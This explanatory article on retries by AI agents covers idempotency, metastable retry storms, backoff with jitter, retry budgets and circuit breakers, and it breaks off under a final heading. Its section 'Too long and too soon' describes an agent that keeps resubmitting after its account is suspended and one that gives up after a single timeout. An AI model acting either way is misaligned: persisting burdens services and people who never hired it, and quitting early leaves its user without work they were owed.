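# When AI agents should stop retrying and back off

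## What is a retry when the client is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls software tools, reads what they return and chooses the next step, until it has a result or something stops it. A retry is another attempt at something that failed. Programs that communicate over a network retry constantly because connections drop and servers restart. Most of these retries are harmless, and the second request succeeds. Retries cause problems when the failure will persist, when the first request had actually worked, or when the server failed because it was overloaded and the retry adds to the load.

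Engineers of distributed systems (many machines that cooperate over a network) have rules about which failures a program should retry, how long it should wait first and when it should give up. They wrote these rules for clients (programs that send requests) that can do little except repeat a request. An AI agent can read the error message, guess the cause and try something different, so it is unclear how many of the rules still apply.

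### An agent files a report

Suppose an employee tells an agent to file a monthly inspection report through a regulator's web service before the end of the day. The service has worked well for months, but this afternoon it has begun to time out. The agent sends its request and receives no response within the time allowed.

The language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send that request itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out tool calls, keeps the history and enforces limits. It gives the model the employee's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model produces a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs, in this case the document to submit and the address to send it to. The harness runs the call, waits, and adds the result to the history, here a timeout error after 30 seconds. Then it passes the history back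 to the model, which produces the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

A single instruction can take many turns of this loop. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten agent applications, from document search to coding and machine learning research, on 4,641 user requests. The applications made 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or about 14 model calls and 25 tool calls per request. Any of these roughly forty calls can fail, though the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

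The failures can also come from either of two services. The agent needs the regulator's service to file, and it needs the service of the company that hosts the model to take any step at all. Different software handles the retries for each.

### Who can try again

When the submission fails, at least six parties are in a position to repeat it:

- The client library, the packaged code that makes the network request, can resend it before any other part of the agent receives an error.
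- A proxy, a server that relays traffic between the agent and the service, can resend it as well.
- The harness can run the tool call again without consulting the model.
- The model can read the error in its history and call the tool again.
- An orchestrating agent, if the filing was a subtask that it delegated, can assign the job a second time or give it to another agent.
- The employee, finding nothing filed, can say "try again".

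Each layer usually has no information about retries in the others. If the library has made three attempts, the model's history normally contains only one error, so the model may reasonably treat its next call as the second attempt when it is the fourth. Each retry in an upper layer can also trigger a full round of retries in the layers below, so the attempts multiply.

The lower layers retry by default. Their settings refer to HTTP status codes, the three-digit numbers included in every web response. Codes in the 400s signal a problem with the request, and codes from 500 up signal a problem with the server. OpenAI's Python library for calling its models retries up to twice after a connection error, any code from 500 up, or one of three codes in the 400s: 408 (request timeout), 409 (conflict) and 429 (too many requests). It waits briefly before retrying and lengthens the wait after each failure,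 which is called backoff. In a published copy of the library's source code, the first delay is set to half a second and the longest to eight seconds.

Other defaults allow more retries. LangChain's *Dealing with API Errors*, a 2024 page from the makers of a popular framework for building agents, gives a default of up to six retries when a model provider returns an error. Oracle's library for ordinary cloud services allows eight attempts within ten minutes, with waits of up to 30 seconds between them. Developers can change all of these numbers, and OpenAI's library accepts both zero and a thousand retries.

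The timeout matters as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI's default is ten minutes, so three attempts that receive no data take half an hour before the harness gets an error. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that the ten minutes limit only the wait for the next piece of data. A response that keeps trickling in therefore never times out.

### The same request, or the same goal

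Zhang and Wang studied an overloaded language model server and define their terms as most engineers would. A call is one request that an application wants answered. The client sends it as one or more attempts, and a retry resends the same prompt with the same settings. A library can't do much else, because it has no information about what the request is for.

An AI agent that fails to file a report with a regulator can submit the same document to the same address again, or it can change the attempt and keep the goal. It might compress the attachments, correct a date, use the regulator's older upload form, or check whether the report has already arrived. People call all of this retrying, but the effects differ. If the service rejected the report because of a badly formatted date, correcting the date solves the problem, while resending the report unchanged doesn't help. If the service is overloaded,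 a reworded report adds as much work as the original did.

Web standards have no obvious category for an AI agent that retries a request. Mark Nottingham, an editor of several of these standards, wrote an older draft that separates retries by users from automatic retries by clients and proxies. The standard he quoted barred proxies from automatically repeating a request that might take effect twice, and allowed other clients to do so only if they had some means of knowing it was safe. He considered retries by scripts on a web page a grey area, and provisionally counted them as user retries because the generic client software does not initiate them. By the same reasoning, a request that a model decides to resend would also count as a user retry. The restriction would then apply to the agent's underlying client library but not to the agent's own decisions to retry, even though no person made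 them.

### Faults that clear, faults that stay, and silence

A temporary fault, such as a server restart or a brief surge of traffic, clears by itself, so a later attempt can succeed. A persistent fault, such as the regulator's suspension of the company's account, remains however many times the agent retries.

Whether a fault is persistent depends partly on the client. TritonAI, a model service at the University of California San Diego, advises its users to retry connection failures, 429s and short-lived server errors, but not codes 400, 401, 403, 404 or 422 unless they change the request or their access. A library can make neither change, but an agent can often correct a malformed request and send it again. If the agent lacks access, someone else usually has to grant it.

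A timeout fits neither description, because it doesn't show whether anything failed. The regulator's service may never have received the report, may still be working on it, or may have filed it and sent a confirmation that came too late. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft web standard, describes a client in this situation, which doesn't know whether its request took effect and so doesn't know whether it can safely repeat it. Zhang and Wang cite production language model services that returned timeout errors to users for calls that the machines behind them went on to finish.

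Whether a repeat is safe then depends on the type of request. An operation is idempotent if doing it many times has the same effect as doing it once. Under HTTP's rules, reading a page and deleting a record are both idempotent. POST, the usual method for submitting something new, is not, so a second POST may file a second report. The draft's remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to the request so that the server can recognise a repeat and carry it out only once. This works only if the service supports it and the repeat is identical. Jena and colleagues forbid reusing a key with different content and recommend that the server reject such a request. An agent that edits its report before resending it therefore needs a new key, and the server will treat the edited version as a new report. After a timeout, it is safer for the agent to check whether the first submission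 arrived, if the service offers a way to do so.

Software makers disagree on whether a client library should resend a request that got no answer. SoftwareMill's *Timeouts and retries* describes another client library for language models, which retries if the connection never opened but not if the request was sent and got no answer, because the server may have done the work and the customer could pay twice. SoftwareMill says the official OpenAI library retries the same list of failures, but Zhang and Wang report that OpenAI's library does resend after a timeout. TritonAI warns that a retry can produce a second response and a second charge, and its public documentation defines no idempotency key that would prevent this.

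### Why a healthy service times out

A service can time out even when nothing is broken. When its load (the rate at which requests arrive) exceeds its capacity (the rate at which it can complete them), the surplus waits in a queue. Zhang and Wang measured this on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, with one graphics processor. When they sent it 3.388 calls a second, its queue grew by 0.605 calls a second, so its capacity was about 2.78 calls a second.

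They then sent calls at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds. This burst left a backlog of about 182 seconds' work, even with the server running at full capacity. Their client timed out each attempt after 120 seconds, so a call that joined the queue at the end of the burst could not get an answer in time.

Engineers distinguish throughput, the rate at which a system completes work of any kind, from goodput, the rate at which it completes work that someone still wants. A server that spends three minutes answering clients that have stopped waiting has full throughput and no goodput. If the regulator's service is doing this, the agent's second submission goes to the back of the same queue, possibly behind its own first one.

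A service under strain can respond with one of two HTTP status codes. Code 503 means that the server cannot handle the request at the moment because of temporary overload or scheduled maintenance, according to http.devtool.tech's *503 Service Unavailable*, which reproduces the wording of an earlier web standard. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines code 429 to mean that the user has sent too many requests in a given time, and it lets the server decide how to identify users and count requests. If a server identifies users by login credentials, for instance, ten agents on one company account share a single allowance, so an agent can get a 429 for its first request of the day.

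Either response may carry a Retry-After header, which gives the client a number of seconds to wait or a date after which to retry. According to http.dev's *Retry-After*, the header indicates when the service is expected to be back if it comes with a 503, and when the client's allowance renews if it comes with a 429. The header is especially useful when a service is overloaded, but it is optional. When Zhang and Wang set a limit on vLLM's queue, the program refused calls beyond the limit with a 503 and no Retry-After. The codes are optional too. Nottingham and Fielding note that replying to every request uses resources, so a server under attack may do better to drop connections, which leaves the client with no explanation.

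A client also can't tell from the status code alone what kind of fault it has met. OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* shows two errors that share the code 429. One reports 24 requests in a minute against a limit of 20, and waiting about a minute should fix it. The other says the customer has exceeded a quota and should check their plan and billing details, and backing off won't fix that. A library that checks only the code treats both errors the same way, but a model also has the message text and could tell them apart.

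### Too long and too soon

An agent can go wrong in two ways when a request fails. Over-persistence means continuing after the agent's own observations show that it cannot succeed without outside help. For example, it submits a report for the fifteenth time after the service has replied that the account is suspended. Premature handoff means giving up, or asking for help, before making reasonable attempts at recovery. For example, after one timeout the agent tells an employee that the service is down and stops, when a second try five minutes later would have worked.

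Whether an agent should retry depends on the cause of the error, not just the number of attempts. Even one retry is too many if the account is suspended. But six submissions over an afternoon of announced maintenance may be sensible if, before each retry, the agent waits as long as the service specifies and checks for a duplicate.

The burden falls on three parties. The employee pays for the agent's model calls and bears the consequences of a duplicate report or a missed deadline. The regulator's service spends capacity on requests that are hopeless or that nobody is waiting for any more. The service's other users wait longer behind the repeated requests. Nearly all the harm from premature handoff falls on the employee, and if anything it spares the other two parties. Much of the harm from retrying too long falls on people who never hired the agent and can't see what it is doing. A developer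 who tunes an agent only to satisfy its user will therefore see most of the harm from stopping too soon but only part of the harm from going on too long.

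## How do retries keep a system down after the first fault has gone?

Suppose the regulator's service began to time out because a backup job slowed its database, and an engineer stopped the job after five minutes. The service may still be timing out hours later, because every client that got no answer has sent its report again, and these extra requests keep the service as overloaded as the backup did. This can happen even though the machines work and no more companies than usual are filing reports.

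Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after the event that started it has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term to the study of distributed systems in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), drawing on years of running such systems at very large scale. The event that starts the overload is the trigger, and the feedback that keeps it going is the sustaining effect. Bronson and colleagues treat the feedback as the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same failed state. An engineer who fixes only one trigger, such as the backup job, leaves the service open to the others.

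In the 1980s, before the pattern had this name, computers on the early internet resent packets of data that were late rather than lost, and the duplicates used up capacity that new packets needed. Network engineers called the result congestion collapse. Brooker, in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, welcomes the 2021 paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, since people who work on control systems, health care and operations research know such problems well.

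### Stable, vulnerable and failed

A system in which an overload can sustain itself can be in one of three states. In the stable state, its load is low enough that it recovers from any temporary overload once the trigger ends. In the vulnerable state, it also works normally, but a large enough trigger would push it into the failed state. In the failed state, it stays overloaded and does very little useful work even after the trigger has gone.

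Operators choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the system serve up to 3,000 a second. The system runs well until the cache fails and the database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

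In the slides for the paper's conference talk, Huang and colleagues show how retries produce the failed state. Their example starts with a service that receives 700 requests a second and can complete 1,000.

1. Another program interferes with the service, and its capacity falls to 600 requests a second.
2. The queue grows by 100 requests a second. Before long the wait exceeds the clients' timeout, so every request times out.
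3. Each client sends its request once more, and the load doubles to 1,400 requests a second.
4. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

Clients send the same 700 new requests per second at the end as at the beginning, and the service has the same capacity. Only the queue and the retries have changed.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a system can't suffer a metastable failure, whatever the trigger, if its normal load is below a certain threshold. The threshold is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply its load or shrink its capacity. With one retry per request, that factor is two, so the service in the example would be stable below 500 requests a second and is vulnerable at 700. If clients retry without limit, no load is low enough to meet this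 condition.

### How many attempts one call produces

The growth in load when each original request produces several attempts is called retry amplification. Suppose that each attempt fails with probability p and that the client makes at most R retries. The client always makes the first attempt. It makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts per call is therefore

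1 + p + p² + … + p^R = (1 − p^(R+1)) / (1 − p).

With three retries and half of all attempts failing, the sum is 1.875. If every attempt fails, it is R + 1, which gives the doubling in the example above.

The formula assumes that attempts fail independently and that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, point out that it can overestimate the number of retries if clients wait between attempts, because a temporary fault may clear in the meantime. It can also underestimate the number if the service is overloaded, because each wave of retries makes the next failure more likely.

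Attempts can multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its guide to running large services, gives the example of a database behind three layers that each make up to four attempts. If the database fails every time, one user action can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on it.

The figure of 64 attempts is a worst case, but a system can approach it quickly as failures become more likely. If only the database fails, the three layers act like a single client with 63 retries. By the formula, the expected number of attempts is only 2 at a failure probability of 50%, because an early retry usually succeeds. It rises to 10 at 90%, 47 at 99% and 64 at 100%. Retries in several layers therefore add little load when few requests fail, but a great deal in an overload, when nearly all of them do. Brooker describes how this misleads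 operators, because adding retries lowers the error rate they check each week but can also turn a small outage into a lasting one.

If several services in a chain fail independently, retries at each layer multiply the load on the next. Mehan and Saluja put an upper bound on the load reaching the last service by raising the single-layer formula to the power of the number of layers. With three layers, three retries per layer and a 50% failure rate, the bound is about 6.6 times the normal load.

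The bound is a poor forecast of peak load, as a simulation of a chain of five services showed. Each service had twice the capacity it normally needed and made up to three retries, with growing waits between them. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, the bound was 10.3 times normal load, but the measured peak was 1.34 times. The queues were finite, so services refused requests once their queues filled, and the waits spread the retries out.

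Even this modest extra load lowered the share of requests that succeeded, from 55.4% without retries to 41.5% with them. Mehan and Saluja explain that retries took places in the queue from new requests and used processing time before failing, and that many of the retries could never have succeeded.

### Why retries alone do not suffice

A load of 1,400 against a capacity of 1,000 isn't enough to explain a lasting failure. Suppose the service in the example refuses any request it can't handle promptly, uses no capacity to refuse it, and completes only requests whose clients are still waiting.

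While capacity is down to 600, some attempts fail and clients retry them. If all attempts are equally likely to fail, about 38% do, and the load settles at about 965 requests a second, well below 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the service can handle the whole load, and the overload ends.

This would be true even if clients never gave up. Suppose a minute of interference leaves 6,000 calls unfinished. While the restored service is overloaded, it completes 1,000 calls a second and clients make only 700 new ones, so the number of unfinished calls falls by 300 a second and reaches zero within 20 seconds. The result is the same whether clients send 1,400 or 14,000 attempts a second, because a retry is another attempt at an existing call, not a new call.

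Suppose the original load is L calls per second, the service can complete C calls per second, and L is less than C. If the trigger leaves B calls unfinished, the overload can last at most B / (C − L) seconds, because the backlog shrinks by C − L calls each second.

Queueing theory has a similar result for retrial queues, in which customers who find the server busy leave and try again later. *Conditions for stability and instability of retrial queueing systems* (2008) cites a 2004 proof by Koba and Kovalenko that, under certain assumptions about the times between attempts, one class of these queues is stable if the arrival rate is below the service rate.

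A lasting collapse therefore requires both retries and wasted work. In the slides' example, the queue is so long that clients have stopped waiting by the time the service answers, and goodput (the rate of useful responses) falls to zero, as Brooker describes. The service still completes 1,000 requests a second, but this doesn't reduce the number of unfinished calls, so the argument above no longer applies.

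Refusing requests can also use up capacity. Google's chapter describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, clients retry them a second later, and the load rises to 10,200, then 10,300. At this point the service would be overloaded even without retries, because new requests alone exceed its capacity. If new requests then fall to 9,000 a second, whether the service recovers depends partly on how much capacity it uses to refuse each request.

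Retries can keep a service down even when refusing a request takes much less work than completing one. Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second, clients make 700 new calls a second and retry until they succeed, and refusing a request takes a tenth as much work as completing one. If 3,700 attempts arrive each second, refusing 3,000 of them takes as much work as completing 300. The service can then complete only 700, which just keeps pace with new calls. The backlog shrinks if fewer attempts arrive each second and grows if more do.

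An overload can also reduce capacity by crashing servers. In another of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second, but its servers start to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 doesn't help, because fewer servers are left to handle it. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any moment, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can restart and stay up.

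### Small differences decide the outcome

A simulation at Amazon Web Services shows how much recovery depends on wasted work. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) modelled a server that can complete 10 requests a second. Its client normally sends 5 a second, waits 5 seconds for each answer and retries up to five times. They raised the client's load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5 and watched for another half hour.

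The server never recovered when its queue had room for 150 requests, even though its original load was half its capacity, but it did recover when the queue had room for 35. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, three times the client's timeout, so the server's work on it is wasted. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits about 3.5 seconds, so its answer usually arrives in time. The shorter queue lets the server recover by making it refuse more requests. The team reproduced the failure with the longer queue on real cloud machines, using a stand-in service that did nothing but wait.

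Huang and colleagues made a real database, MongoDB, collapse while it was running on three machines. Their client completed about 6,200 operations a second, with a timeout of 3 seconds and up to four retries. They triggered the collapse by briefly cutting the processor time available to the main machine.

| Processor time removed | Length of cut | Original load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
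| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 a second | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and goodput fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. The database was still down when the experiment ended after 500 seconds. If the same disturbance had been one second shorter, it would have left the database unharmed. Huang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is a matter of degree and depends on the load and on the size and length of the trigger. An operator whose service has survived ten brief disturbances therefore has little assurance that it will survive a slightly longer one.

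### The outages on record

To find out how common these failures are, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for a temporary trigger, feedback that made the problem worse and continued after the trigger had gone, and typical remedies such as cutting load. Many reports were vague, so the researchers used judgement and marked the doubtful cases.

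"Metastable Failures in the Wild" lists 21 incidents in its main table. AWS, Google and Microsoft Azure had four each, and the other nine were elsewhere, including at IBM, Spotify and Facebook. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations or undetected bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load.

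Retries were the most common sustaining effect by far. Huang and colleagues attribute 11 of the 21 incidents to them in their text and a twelfth, the AWS outage of December 2021, in their table. In that outage, a planned expansion overloaded a network, connections timed out, and retries led to more timeouts. One of the other 11 incidents fits their own definition poorly. In it, a database running at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered by itself after about ten minutes, once the trigger had gone.

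The share sustained by retries is rough for other reasons too. Companies publish reports mainly on their worst outages, and extra load from retries was one of the signs the researchers searched for, so they were more likely to find failures of this kind. The survey is evidence that retries have prolonged many serious outages, but it can't show what fraction of all outages they prolong.

Of the 18 incidents with a recorded duration, seven lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted just over three days. Engineers often began by fixing the trigger, for instance by reversing a faulty change, but that doesn't end a metastable failure. They then had to break the feedback, which they did by cutting load directly in more than 55% of the incidents. Other engineers restarted servers, added capacity or changed a policy, such as how often clients may retry. Huang and colleagues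 note that engineers who don't understand the feedback can't easily tell how far to cut the load, which prolongs the outage and leads to drastic steps like restarts.

### Can engineers predict the next collapse?

The survey explains past failures, whereas an operator wants to know whether a particular service is at risk. Load tests can show this, but each may take a day or more, and a service has many settings to vary. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model instead. The model describes a service by two numbers, the requests in its queue and the failed requests waiting to be retried, and calculates how they are likely to change starting from any pair of values.

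In the paper's main example, a server can complete 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds and retry three times. After the load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, the queue is still full 600 seconds later. Without retries, the same queue has no metastable failure, because it always drains if requests arrive more slowly than the server completes them.

Huang and colleagues describe the failed state as a permanent overload. Alvaro and colleagues model it as a condition that a system enters quickly and leaves very slowly, so the system can recover without help, but this may take far longer than anyone can wait. They can estimate how long recovery would take and how much a given remedy would shorten it. In the example, limiting new requests to 8 a second brings a quick recovery. Huang and colleagues' safety condition guarantees recovery only below 2.5 a second,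 because each request can produce four attempts. An operator who relied on that condition would turn away far more customers than necessary.

Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Modeling Metastability* that a system can't have a metastable state unless it contains a feedback cycle, in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value. The proof uses a simplified model that tracks only how work flows between components. A cycle alone doesn't make a system metastable. An ordinary queue has a cycle, because requests left over from one moment are still there the next, but it recovers.

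In an extreme retry storm from the same model, a server completes three requests per round, and clients resend requests once too many are waiting. A burst of eight requests clears, but a burst of ten leaves the server with three new retries for every three requests it completes, so it stays busy forever even if clients make no new calls.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, reject the usual definition of a metastable failure as a self-sustaining overload. They argue that this definition describes a symptom, not the cause, and misses failures with other symptoms. In one incident they studied, at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

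The underlying fault can be defined as a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to steady itself can disturb the next. In a retry storm, clients resend requests to complete unfinished calls, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order, so it spends time on retries of requests it has already answered. Newer requests then wait longer, and their clients resend them too. A system can contain this fault for years without failing. It fails when the order of its work keeps favouring the disturbing steps over the steadying ones.

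Both definitions cover the same retry-storm failures, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is too much load, the obvious response is to cut load. If the problem is the order of work, the server can instead keep retries in a separate queue and handle original requests first. In the model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, this prevents the collapse without the delays caused by making clients wait longer between attempts. However, the server must be able to recognise a retry, which is easy when a client library resends an identical request with a label and much harder when an AI agent has reworded the request.

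## What do backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers do, and where do they fail?

A lasting collapse needs both retries and wasted work, so engineers can try to reduce either one. Clients can send fewer retries or spread them out, and services can stop working on requests that nobody is waiting for.

Retries make calls more reliable with little extra work, and banning them to prevent retry storms would give up that gain. *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* (Ghadge, 2024) gives the example of a service that fails one call in 100. If the client retries each failure once, only one call in 10,000 still fails. This assumes that the two attempts fail independently, which they don't in an overload. Engineers therefore want clients to retry when failures are rare and isolated, and to hold back when a service is overloaded. But each client sees only its own failures, so it has to guess which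 situation it is in.

### Why clients should wait a random time

The simplest remedy is to wait before retrying, and exponential backoff doubles that wait after each failure, up to a cap. If k is the number of retries the client has already made, the next wait is min(cap, base × 2^k). With a base of one second and a cap of 60, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, and then 60 seconds each time.

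AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) points out that if clients only double their waits, those that fail together also retry together. Suppose 1,000 clients lose their connections at the same moment. The server recovers a second later and can accept 100 requests a second, but it refuses the rest. All 1,000 clients retry after one second, and 900 fail. Those 900 retry two seconds later, and 800 fail. The last 100 clients get through on the tenth retry, about five minutes after the fault. The server could have handled all 1,000 requests in ten seconds, so it was idle for most of that time.

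Jitter breaks up the clusters by making each wait random. In the version called full jitter, the client waits

random(0, min(cap, base × 2^k)).

On the fifth retry, each client now picks a moment within a 16-second window. Even if all 1,000 were still retrying, their requests would arrive at about 62 a second, which the server can handle. By a rough estimate, nearly all clients get through within half a minute.

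In a comparison by Vercel, a web hosting company, backoff without jitter makes clients do the most work and takes the longest to finish. Full jitter needs the least client work, but a client can be randomly assigned a wait close to zero. Equal jitter randomises only half of the wait, which guarantees a minimum wait but takes much longer to finish.

Vercel also describes Google Cloud's outage of June 2025, in which tasks restarted without randomised backoff (jitter) and all hit the same database table. Recovery took about 2 hours and 40 minutes in one region, compared with roughly 40 minutes elsewhere, because engineers had to limit how fast tasks could start.

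Valkey, an open-source data store project, reports a similar problem at Uber. When one server slowed down, every client that had just used it got the same error, closed its connection and immediately opened a new one. The slowdown might have passed in seconds, but the new connections drove the processor to 100% and the server stopped responding. Uber's engineers had to block traffic to it with firewall rules.

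Many client libraries now include backoff and jitter. Most of AWS's own libraries support both, according to a 2023 update to *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker, 2015). Under the standard setting described in AWS's *Retry behavior*, a client waits longer after being told it is sending too many requests than after a network timeout.

### When waiting reduces the load

Brooker's *What is Backoff For?* separates short overloads from long ones. A short overload lasts about as long as clients are willing to wait, and backoff helps by moving requests from the peak to a quieter time. In a long overload, backoff helps only if it reduces the total work, and whether it does depends on the clients.

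A website with a million customers who each visit about once a day gets about 12 visits a second. If the site fails and each customer retries three times, the load settles at about 46 requests a second, whether the retries are one second or ten minutes apart. New customers keep arriving at the same rate because they learn of the failure only after their first attempt.

When a worker waits for each answer before sending its next request, backing off after a failure delays its later requests as well as the retry. If each answer takes a tenth of a second, ten such workers send 100 requests a second. If every request fails just as quickly and each worker then waits 0.9 seconds, they send only ten a second, which cuts the load by 90%.

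In Brooker's simulations, backoff had almost no effect on retry amplification when there were a very large number of clients and a long overload. With a few serial clients, it prevented the amplification and reduced the number of first attempts. Backoff also works well in TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, because slowing a sender down reduces what it sends.

The number of tasks running in parallel matters, not the number of machines. A single program that starts a new thread for every job resembles the million customers, because new jobs don't wait for old ones to finish. Likewise, a company that starts a new AI agent for every incoming email resembles the million customers, while one agent that waits for each tool result is a serial client.

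Backoff can make a long overload last longer. Brooker notes that the postponed retries act as a hidden queue, which the service must clear before it fully recovers.

### What backoff did for real bugs

Engineers often recommend backoff to repair systems that have already collapsed. In *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems* (2023), Qian, Fan and colleagues tested this advice. They searched the bug reports of 13 widely used open-source systems and found 33 vicious cycles, in which an event degrades the system and the degradation causes more such events. Eight came from clients that retried without adequate limits.

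The researchers reproduced four of the eight cycles, found the retry loops in the source code and added exponential backoff. This prevented three of them. In the fourth, the retried request was sent inside a heartbeat, the regular signal that shows a machine is still running. Delaying the heartbeat would have made the machine appear dead.

Three out of four is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers chose the waits by hand after studying each system. In one case, the server cached an answer for a limited time. If the cap on the wait between retries was longer than that, every retry arrived after the answer had expired and the client never got it. A cap that is too low can let too many requests through. Once 10,000 clients have all reached a cap of 60 seconds, they still send about 167 requests a second between them, and Qian and colleagues warn that the same cycle can then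 return.

Backoff doesn't help when the request itself does the damage, because waiting longer only delays the next failure. In another seven of the 33 cases, a client kept resending a request that crashed or blocked whichever server received it. One database query needed more memory than a server was allowed to use, so it crashed the first server, then crashed a second when the client resent it there.

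Qian and colleagues built a tool that looks for the same error on several machines, finds the request those machines have in common and blocks further copies. It prevented two of the three such cycles they could reproduce. The tool treats two requests as the same if their text is more than 90% similar. This suits a client library, which resends the same request, but an AI agent that rewrites a harmful request could get past the filter.

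### Retry budgets

A limit of three retries per call lets the load quadruple when every call fails. A retry budget instead limits retries as a share of all traffic. Engineers usually implement it as a token bucket, a counter that goes up when calls succeed and down when the client retries.

Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* gives an example in which each success adds 0.1 token to a bucket. A retry uses one token, so ten successes add enough for one retry. If the bucket is empty, the client reports the failure without retrying.

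The table shows the effect for a client that makes 1,000 new calls a second and retries each call at most three times. The figures hold if attempts fail independently and the client has used up any tokens it started with.

| Attempts that fail | Load without a budget | Load with a budget | Calls that succeed without a budget | Calls that succeed with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,020 a second | 1,020 a second | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
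| 50% | 1,875 a second | 1,053 a second | 94% | 53% |
| 100% | 4,000 a second | 1,000 a second | 0% | 0% |

The budget has no effect when few attempts fail and stops retries completely when all of them fail. The drawback appears in the middle row, where half of all attempts fail and the bucket treats random failures and overload alike. If the failures are random, for instance because of a bad network link, retries would make most calls succeed, but the budget prevents this. If the service is overloaded, the 94% is unrealistic because extra attempts would push the failure rate up.

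Retry budgets differ in size and in how retries are counted. Slides from a 2018 USENIX conference for reliability engineers give a rule associated with Google that limits retries to 10% of a client's outgoing requests. Oliver (2016), in *Retry Budgets*, describes the default in Finagle, a networking library from Twitter, which allows retries equal to 20% of requests, plus a minimum of ten a second. Unused credits expire after ten seconds, so a client can't save them up over a quiet hour and use them all in an outage.

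In Huang and colleagues' example, retries doubled the load on a service from 700 requests a second to 1,400, above its capacity of 1,000. Either limit would have let the service recover. If all 700 requests come from one large client, the 10% rule limits the load to about 778 a second and Finagle's default limits it to 850, so the queue drains once the interference ends. The 10% rule leaves more room for growth, keeping the load within capacity up to 900 new requests a second, compared with 825 under Finagle's default.

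Retry budgets are less effective when the same traffic comes from many small clients. If 1,000 clients each send less than one request a second, Finagle's minimum alone permits up to 10,000 retries a second, so the budget hardly limits them. A token bucket that starts full has a similar weakness, because 1,000 clients that start with ten tokens each can make 10,000 retries before all the buckets are empty.

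Brooker simulated this by dividing the same traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. As the number of clients grew, the token bucket behaved more as if there were no budget. Clients could share one bucket, but having to find and communicate with each other would make the system much more complex. AI agents are likely to have the same problem. An agent that has its own bucket and makes only a few dozen calls for one task may shut down before the budget limits its retries.

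### Circuit breakers

Budgets still let every first attempt through, even to a service that has been down for an hour. A circuit breaker stops those as well. It takes its name from the switch that cuts the electricity in a house before a wire overheats, and it has three states. DZone, a website for programmers, describes them with sample settings:

- Closed: requests pass through normally. After ten errors in a row, the breaker opens.
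- Open: every call fails immediately, without reaching the service. After 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open.
- Half-open: one request goes through as a test. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

Suppose a client makes ten calls a second and the service is down for five minutes. Without a breaker, the client sends 3,000 requests, or 12,000 if it retries each one three times. With a breaker on these settings, it sends about 20. Calls that fail at once also don't tie up the client's memory and connections until they time out. A website can use the time saved to show its pages without the failed feature.

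The main objection to circuit breakers is that large services rarely fail as a whole. Brooker's *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* gives the example of a database that divides customers' records among three groups of machines by the first letter of the customer's name (A to H, I to R and S to Z). A convention for people named Aaron overloads the first group, while the other two work normally.

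If requests are spread evenly and every request to the first group fails, the client sees a failure rate of 33%. A breaker that opens at 25% turns this partial failure into a complete one by cutting off Jane and Tracy, whose records are fine, while one that opens at 50% never opens. To do better, the client would have to predict whether a particular call will work, and Brooker argues that clients usually don't, and shouldn't, know that much about a service's internal structure.

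An AI agent could have the same problem with the regulator's web service. If uploads time out but status checks still work, a single breaker for the whole service would block both, and the agent couldn't find out whether its first upload had arrived. A separate breaker for each operation would avoid this, but only if the service's faults are also confined to individual operations.

### Switching off only the retries

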